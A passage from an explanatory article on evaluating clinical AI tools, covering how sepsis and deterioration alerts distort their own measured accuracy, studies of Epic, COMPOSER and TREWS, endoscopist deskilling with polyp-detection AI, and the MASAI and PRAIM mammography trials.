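Suppose the hospital retrains the model on this log. Half of the 100 flagged patients have infections that respond quickly to antibiotics, and half have infections that do not. In each group, 25 of the 50 patients would deteriorate if nobody acted. Staff prevent 24 of these events in the responsive group and 6 in the other, so the log contains one event among the responsive patients (2%) and 19 among the others (38%). The retrained model rates the responsive patients as nearly as safe as those who were never flagged, and it stops flagging them. Staff then get no warning for the patients they were best able to help, and the 24 events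 they had been preventing occur.

A routine test before release would not catch the mistake. On the old log, the new model has a precision of 38% instead of 20% and almost the same sensitivity (63% instead of 67%), so it looks like an improvement.

### Correcting for treatment

The simplest remedy is to judge the model only on patients whom staff did not treat, since nobody has altered their outcomes. But this gives a biased estimate because staff don't choose whom to treat at random. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients look ill, and 40 of those would deteriorate without treatment. The other 50 look well, and 10 of those would deteriorate. Staff treat 40 of the ill-looking patients and 20 of the well-looking ones. Of the 10 ill-looking patients they leave untreated, 8 deteriorate, and so do 6 of the 30 well-looking ones. Precision among untreated patients is 14 in 40, or 35%, although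 the true figure for all 100 flagged patients is 50%.

Weighting fixes this by letting each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who received treatment. Staff left one in five ill-looking patients untreated, so each of them counts five times, and their 8 events become 40. Staff left three in five well-looking patients untreated, so each counts 5/3 times, and their 6 events become 10. That gives 50 events among 100 patients, which is correct. In general,

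weight of an untreated patient = 1 / P(untreated | *x*)

where *x* is everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the patient's risk. The method assumes that the record contains all of *x*. If a nurse called the doctor because a patient looked grey, and nobody wrote that down, the weights will be wrong. Staff must also leave some patients of every kind untreated. If they treat 49 of every 50 very ill patients, the estimate for that group rests on a single person with a weight of 50.

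In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) adapt the control chart, a tool from industrial quality control. Their chart adds up the gaps between predicted and observed outcomes among untreated patients and raises an alarm when the running total crosses a limit. They recalculate the limit as data arrive, because updates to the model and changes in clinicians' trust affect which patients go untreated. The chart tests whether the predicted risk is still accurate for patients with given characteristics. Overall precision would be a poor measure to chart because it changes whenever staff treat a different mix of patients.

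Feng and colleagues show that the chart is valid if the record captures everything relevant about the choice to treat, which weighting also requires. It is also valid if the record misses something but the resulting bias stays constant over time. A hospital can then detect a change in the model without knowing its true accuracy. This second condition is less demanding, but it no longer holds if staff start to trust the alert more and treat different patients because of it. Over-trust can also delay detection of a failing model, since staff who treat nearly everyone flagged leave few untreated patients to chart.

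A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding a random share of alerts, as Penda did with its shadow group. But hiding a sepsis warning that staff already rely on is hard to justify.

### Harmful predictions that stay accurate

Performativity can also make a harmful model look good. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine doctors who use a survival model to decide which cancer patients should have radiotherapy. The model correctly predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the doctors stop giving them radiotherapy, even though these tumours respond well to it. The patients now die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the prediction of short survival remains accurate.

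The same problem could occur in intensive care. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as unlikely to survive, of whom 50 would die with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment and 80 die, the model's precision rises from 50% to 80%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated before deployment, meaning that its predicted risks match actual risks, and equally well calibrated afterwards, then using it has not changed outcomes. Such a model has not helped with the decisions it was supposed to improve. Stable calibration therefore shouldn't reassure teams monitoring a model that is meant to change outcomes, though it tends to.

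Sepsis alerts can also inflate their own measured accuracy, because the definition of sepsis depends partly on what staff do. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses the common Sepsis-3 criteria, which require organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. It treats an infection as suspected when staff take a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient meets one of the two requirements. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, a false alarm can then be counted as correct.

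### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known sepsis alert is part of the electronic record system sold by the US company Epic Systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted its first version, released in 2018. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found an AUC of 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance). The test also found a sensitivity of 33% (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) and a precision of 12% (the share of flagged cases that were sepsis), according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. That review pooled later studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

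Some of the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy came from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether a patient had sepsis and when it began.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined whether the model's warnings came before clinicians had recognised sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, each time excluding more of the late predictions.

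| Predictions counted | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before staff ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered such a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score and set off an alert to that doctor. Performativity is not a good explanation for the fall in AUC from 0.87 to 0.47, because the outcomes are the same in every row. Any model would lose some accuracy when predicting earlier, because it has fewer test results to draw on, but an AUC of 0.47 means this one gave no useful warning before staff acted.

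A weak model can still be part of a setup that helps patients. Tarabichi and colleagues randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to care with Epic's alert and an automatic message to a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. An alert can speed up treatment even when it comes after a doctor first suspects sepsis, particularly if it also reaches the pharmacist who prepares the drugs.

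### Version 2 in the 2026 studies

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

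| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians ordered tests or antibiotics | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 is a clear improvement. It did better than version 1 at every site, and it loses little accuracy when the evaluation counts only predictions made before clinicians acted. But three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, and thresholds do not transfer between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the cases it catches at 14.

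The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using such early scores. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of cases there. Many of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

Version 2's alerts were live during the study, so its measured accuracy could be too low because staff prevented cases, or too high because alerts led to more cultures and antibiotics. Version 1 ran silently alongside it, but its figures could be distorted too, because when staff prevent a case that both versions flagged, both appear to have raised a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the switch, which suggests the two distortions were small or cancelled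 each other out.

Silent tests avoid this problem because nobody sees the scores, so reactions to them can't hide a decline in accuracy or create the appearance of one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 in shadow mode for 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They found an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 criteria, within the range of the live sites. They also checked accuracy weekly for over five months and detected no drift.

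Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against two other official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition mid-year could easily mistake the resulting shift for a change in the model's performance.

The choice of what to count matters even more in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran version 2 silently, without local tuning, at three hospitals around Boston. When they took one score per hospitalisation, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The first method uses a septic patient's highest score in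 the eight hours before onset, a window nobody could have identified at the time, and ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

The 0.62 figure may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, but they used locally tuned models and averaged the results differently.

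A common refinement is to mute further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital can run the same simulation on its own logs before muting alerts.

### COMPOSER and the deaths that did not happen

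Accuracy studies don't show whether patients do better. Some of the most cited evidence that they do comes from COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from UC San Diego that went live in two of the university's emergency departments in December 2022. To limit false alarms, it labels a patient indeterminate when the data differ too much from its training cases. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses answered more than half by saying they would notify a physician immediately and dismissed about 6% without a response. The pattern held steady for five months, so there was no sign of alert fatigue.

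Both departments had the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Boussina and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian structural time-series model to data from before launch, to estimate how outcomes moved with trends, seasons and the mix of patients. They then used the model to project what would have happened after launch without the alert. The period before launch covered 5,065 patients with sepsis over 705 days, and the period after covered 1,152 over 145 days.

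| | Before | Projected without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |

The bundle is a standard set of early tests and treatments. The study's main result is that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than projected, or 22 lives saved. The observed death rate fell by 0.8 points between the two periods. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the effect, come from the model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. The observed fall alone amounts to about 9 lives saved, and its rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.1-point rise in mortality to a 2.7-point fall.

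The projection could still be right. The five months with the alert ran from December to April, when respiratory infections are common, while the earlier period included two summers. But patients were no sicker on the available measures, since the median organ failure score, chronic illness score and lactate level were the same in both periods. The expected rise must therefore come largely from the season, the trend or some other input, and the model had data from only two earlier winters, both disrupted by Covid-19.

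The number of patients with sepsis also rose, from 7.2 a day to 7.9. Winter may explain that too. But if the alert led staff to test and treat mild infections that they would not previously have recorded as sepsis, it added about 110 patients who were likely to survive anyway. Without them, the 109 deaths would be among about 1,040 patients, a rate of 10.5%, and the observed improvement would disappear. The stable severity scores are evidence against this, though a median can easily stay the same despite a shift of that size.

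The estimated increase in bundle use is more reliable, because the projected rate barely differs from the earlier one. Boussina and colleagues suggest that better treatment may explain the lower mortality, but the increase in bundle use can't account for most of it. Five more patients in every 100 received the full bundle. If about 11% of them would otherwise have died, and the bundle saved them all, mortality would fall by less than 0.6 percentage points. The rest of the drop would have to come from faster treatment that the bundle measure misses, from those five patients being much sicker than the others, or from something other than the alert. Bundle use rose at both hospitals, but mortality fell significantly at only one.

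### TREWS and the problem of who responds quickly

The evidence for TREWS instead comes from comparing patients by how quickly clinicians acted on the alert. Adams and colleagues monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the alert had identified. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

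Clinicians did not choose at random which alerts to confirm promptly. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 700 concern patients with obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and 300 concern puzzling cases with a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the puzzling ones, and prompt confirmation does not affect survival. Mortality would be 11.4% among patients with a prompt confirmation (74 of 650) and 16.0% among the others (56 of 350). The gap of 4.6 percentage points would come entirely from the different mix of patients in each group.

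The published difference is adjusted, but adjustment can remove this bias only if the record shows what made a case puzzling. The bias could also work in the opposite direction if clinicians hurry to the patients who look closest to death. COMPOSER's data have the same weakness. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a physician, but nurses probably made that promise when sepsis was most likely.

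Even a perfect adjustment would measure only the benefit of responding quickly to TREWS rather than slowly. A hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know how patients would fare with it compared with the existing workflow. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one TREWS hospital where that workflow already included a pop-up that fired on fixed criteria. Taj and colleagues declined to average the TREWS and COMPOSER results because the results estimate different quantities.

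A staggered launch gives a more useful comparison. Escobar and colleagues, whose study is also in that review, followed the introduction of a deterioration alert across 19 hospitals. Specialist nurses reviewed the scores remotely. The study compared patients who reached the alert threshold with similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the alert. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The hospitals did not launch in random order, but the comparison includes everyone who reached the threshold, whether or not staff responded.

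### Deterioration alerts in New Jersey

In July 2026, Nahass and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* on the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of serious decline from any cause, including sepsis. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the hospital group that ran the programme, reports that deaths among the study's 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals adopted it. The share of these patients' hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

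RWJBarnabas used monitoring to configure its alerts from the start. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a committee began work at the group's main hospital in February 2023. The committee checked how often alerts fired and for which patients, made the system less sensitive, and decided to alert the response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, lists the rules that suppress alerts, for example when a patient is already in intensive care or has set off a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

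Pennic also writes that the study proved the alerts reduced mortality. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, is right to call the link an association, because a lot else changed in these hospitals. A co-author told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that RWJBarnabas Health had standardised its response teams and made a full team available around the clock. According to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, the group also introduced a sepsis alert and a review of patient deaths. It was moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system until late 2024. The group itself attributes the benefit to a combination of training, awareness, alerts and response teams.

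The published percentages also suggest that the patients changed. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, which is a 24% reduction in the odds of death, but the risk-adjusted reduction is 18%. Adjustment removes about a quarter of the raw improvement, presumably because the later patients were at lower risk to begin with. The alert programme could have contributed to this, because patients count as high-risk when their score passes 60, and the score depends on what staff record. If newly trained nurses measure vital signs more often, they will catch brief peaks in less ill patients, which could push those patients' scores past 60.

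The remaining 18% is large compared with the effects of older warning scores. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, found at best small and inconsistent reductions in deaths and cardiac arrests when hospitals used such scores to trigger a response. A better model or a better-staffed team could explain the difference, but so could the before-and-after design.

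Another study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, made up for the missing comparison group by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it on four general medical wards. The two groups are nearly alike, but only patients above the threshold set off an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at that score is probably due to the alert and the response to it. This method, called regression discontinuity, does not require randomising patients or switching the alert off. It assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold, and it cannot measure the effect on patients far above it, who are in the most danger.

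Escalations of care were 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it. These escalations included calls to the rapid response team. In New Jersey, such calls rose by 12 points, and the rise counted as a sign of success. On the four wards, the alert brought nurses and doctors together early so that they could avoid an emergency call, whereas in New Jersey it went straight to the emergency team. A hospital that monitors these calls therefore has to decide, before looking at the numbers, whether its own alert setup should make them rise or fall.

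## Cancer screening: skill loss and outcomes that arrive years later

The benefits of cancer screening, if any, appear years after the examination. Programmes therefore rely on what they can count immediately, such as how many growths or tumours their doctors find. AI now marks suspicious spots for doctors in colonoscopy and mammography, and it usually raises those counts. But the counts can rise even as doctors get worse at finding growths or tumours without AI, and a higher count doesn't guarantee that fewer patients will fall ill later.

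### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The endoscopist looks mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining). The endoscopist then decides whether the box marks an actual polyp.

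The standard measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It is an early stand-in for the outcome that matters, how many patients later develop bowel cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher detection rates develop fewer of these cancers. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

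Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how the same doctors perform when the AI is off. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of the ACCEPT trial. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

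The main comparison used only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months or so before the launch and 648 from the three months after. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the launch, while doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (11% to 47%). The rate fell at all four centres. It fell most at the two that had the highest rates to begin with, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

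Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062). The additional misses were therefore probably small growths, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to confirm this.

### Why the usual dashboard would miss it

A hospital that uses the AI in every examination has no record of how its doctors now perform without it. Suppose its doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the AI arrived and 34% once they had it. Over the next year, their unaided rate falls to 22% and their rate with the AI falls to 30%. The dashboard shows only the 30%, which is still above the original 28%, so the hospital doesn't learn that its doctors now find adenomas in fewer patients without the AI.

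The Polish centres did have unaided examinations to compare, and the verdict on the AI depends on which ones a reader picks.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch, no AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the launch, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the launch, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection with the AI is about 3 points higher than on AI-off days in the same months, but about 3 points lower than in the months before the launch. Neither difference is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues infer that the randomised trials may have overstated the AI's benefit. If doctors in those trials used AI on some patients and examined the control patients without it, their unaided performance may have dropped, which would have lowered detection in the control group.

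### Lost skill, changed habits or a busier clinic

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the launch to 1,382 after it. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that fatigue or lack of time could explain the fall in detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

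The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, but that alone can't explain much of the drop in detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so a five-point fall in the share of older patients would lower the overall rate by only about one point. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection. The adjustment can't cover any other differences between people from the waiting list and other patients, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

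The results from days when the AI was on are a further reason for doubt. If doctors had become careless only when the AI was off, detection with the AI should have exceeded the old 28.4%, because the tool normally adds several points, but it was 25.3%. Something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day. It could have been a heavier workload, patients with fewer adenomas, or doctors inspecting the bowel less thoroughly whether or not the AI was on. The study had no records of how long each withdrawal took, which might have helped to separate these explanations.

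Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They chose a short window to limit the effect of long-term trends, and point out that the fall persisted after adjustment. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, which suggests a mechanism. Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real, in a reply printed alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

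### What later studies found

The most direct test so far found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

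| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which makes a fall as large as the Polish one, 0.69, unlikely in that setting. The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret because they were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. A few of them also did only a small number of examinations in the last phase.

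Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades after doctors stop using AI, which fits a change of habit better than a loss of ability. That would be reassuring about retraining, but less so for a hospital where the AI is sometimes unavailable, because its doctors would alternate as the Polish doctors did.

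*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura and colleagues, followed one centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023. Endoscopists who used the AI for some patients maintained their detection rate in the patients they examined without it. The strongest endoscopists improved, though over three years they could have done so for reasons other than the AI.

A large American study removes one doubt about the trials, though it has no data on unaided skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes over 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities, where 42 facilities were randomly selected to receive AI and 97 served as controls. Detection rose with the AI among endoscopists of every skill level. If the control facilities had no such AI, its use can't have made their doctors worse, so a weakened control group is unlikely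 to explain the gain.

There is still little evidence that using AI causes deskilling in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. That is enough to justify measuring how clinicians perform without AI, but not enough to justify withdrawing a tool that raises detection.

### Measuring performance with the AI off

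In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position that hospitals should monitor detection rates before, during and after introducing AI. Van de Sande and colleagues go further, calling for separate audits of performance with and without AI and scheduled periods of "AI-off practice" to maintain unaided skills.

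By the formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial, an AI-off audit needs about 810 examinations in each period to detect a fall from 28% to 22% with 80% power. Allowing for similarities among one doctor's patients would raise that number. A single endoscopist's rate over 100 AI-off examinations has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the hospital would have to pool its doctors' results to detect a 6-point fall and could not fairly rank them individually. It should also set the AI-off days by calendar date, as the Polish centres did, because doctors who choose for themselves may keep the AI on for difficult patients.

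Doctors who know that the AI is off might concentrate harder than they would during an unexpected outage. Showing doctors recorded videos with known polyps, with and without the AI's boxes, would avoid the problem of changing patients, but it would test how well they recognize polyps and not how thoroughly they move the camera.

Hospitals' responses so far have mostly been less specific. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that the American hospital group Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System is more relaxed. He once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen in an emergency, but the technology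 improved until they seldom needed to.

Chehade's precedent supports letting a skill go once the replacement covers nearly every case. Polyp detection has not clearly reached that point, because someone still has to expose the whole lining to the camera, and the AI can only mark polyps that the camera shows. Hospitals also need staff who can find polyps without the AI during an outage. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that no solution to deskilling is established yet.

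### Interval cancers

In breast screening, counting interval cancers comes closer to measuring what patients care about. An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers even though they were visible on the earlier images, and others grew quickly after the screening.

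A detection rate can rise because radiologists find more dangerous tumours early, or because they find more tumours that would never have caused harm, which is known as overdiagnosis. Finding dangerous tumours earlier should reduce the number of interval cancers, but finding harmless ones does not.

With screening every two years, the count of interval cancers among women screened today will not be complete for two years, and the programme then has to collect diagnoses from hospitals and cancer registries. By that time it may have changed its software or thresholds. Interval cancers are also rare, at under 2 per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial below, so a clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect fewer than 20.

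### The Swedish trial

MASAI is the first randomised trial of AI in mammography to report interval cancers. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software scored the images for risk, sent them to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious findings. This changed both the information radiologists had and how many of them read each woman's images, and it cut the number of readings by about 44%.

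Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) compared AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to HealthDay (2026), the trial randomised 105,934 women, and the rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
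| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here covers both kinds of cancer in the table, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

The trial's main conclusion is that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning no more than 20% worse, a margin fixed in advance. Interval cancers were 12% less frequent with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The press release carried by ecancer presents this uncertain estimate as a finding, saying that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Establishing a 12% reduction with 80% power would take about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

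The same release reports 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes in the AI group and 59 in the group without AI. The difference is encouraging, but a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.11.

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031, according to epocrates), but it is less impressive than it looks because detecting more cancers raises sensitivity even if interval cancers don't fall. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, which would have raised sensitivity to 78.4% with no fall in interval cancers. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. There were 11 fewer, and even the optimistic end of the margin of error, 37 fewer, is only about half of the extra cancers found.

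So most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may spare women harsher treatment. Others may never have caused harm. The next screening round will help to tell these apart, because if AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, that round should find fewer cancers among women whose earlier screening used AI.

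MASAI still gives a programme short of radiologists strong evidence that AI can reduce the number of readings without more false alarms or a large increase in missed cancers. The concern from the Polish study could apply if radiologists who read with AI also read for the control group and became less careful when doing so. A programme could check this by comparing the control group's rate of interval cancers with the rate before the trial.

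### When users choose whether to use the AI

Most hospitals let doctors decide when to use the AI, which makes the hospitals' own records a misleading guide to its effect. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had given up on the tool because of distracting false alarms. In a hospital with this pattern, comparing examinations with and without AI largely means comparing younger doctors with older ones. Among the Norwegians, the less experienced group's detection rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than the experienced group's before anyone had used AI, so a hospital could easily credit the tool with a difference it didn't cause.

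Germany's nationwide PRAIM study covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could open it in an ordinary viewer or in one with AI. The AI viewer labelled examinations that looked clearly normal. It also had a "safety net", a warning that appeared when a radiologist was about to clear an examination the AI had rated highly suspicious. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer, as happened for 260,739 women.

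Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, a relative difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

Those figures are adjusted for which radiologists read the examination and for how the AI had classified the images. The AI ran in the background on all examinations, so its classification was also available for the control group. The adjustment uses overlap weighting, which first estimates the probability *e* that an examination with given characteristics would be read with AI. Each examination read with AI then gets a weight of 1 − *e*, and each one read without it gets a weight of *e*.

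In an invented example, two pairs of radiologists each read 10,000 examinations, and AI makes no difference to how many cancers either pair finds. The first pair uses AI for 80% of its examinations and finds 7 cancers per 1,000. The second uses it for 20% and finds 5 per 1,000.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 56 cancers in 8,000 | 14 in 2,000 |
| Second pair | 10 in 2,000 | 40 in 8,000 |
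| Unweighted rate per 1,000 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Weighted rate per 1,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Without weighting, a useless AI appears to find 1.2 extra cancers per 1,000, more than the whole effect in PRAIM. Weighting gives both pairs equal influence on both sides of the comparison, which removes the difference.

Like the weighting of untreated sepsis patients, this can balance only what the researchers recorded. Suppose a radiologist uses the AI when a woman has reported a lump, or when the radiologist sees something odd on the image that the software doesn't flag. The AI group would then contain more cancers for reasons that neither the reader's identity nor the AI's classification captures. The bias could run the other way if radiologists used the AI to get through easy cases quickly. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

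The safety net provides a check that does not depend on a control group. Its warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. The second reader would have caught some of those cancers anyway, so 0.8 probably overstates what the warnings added, but the figure still makes a real increase in detection plausible. PRAIM did not report interval cancers, so its results can't show how many of the additional diagnoses helped the women.

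### What early counts can support

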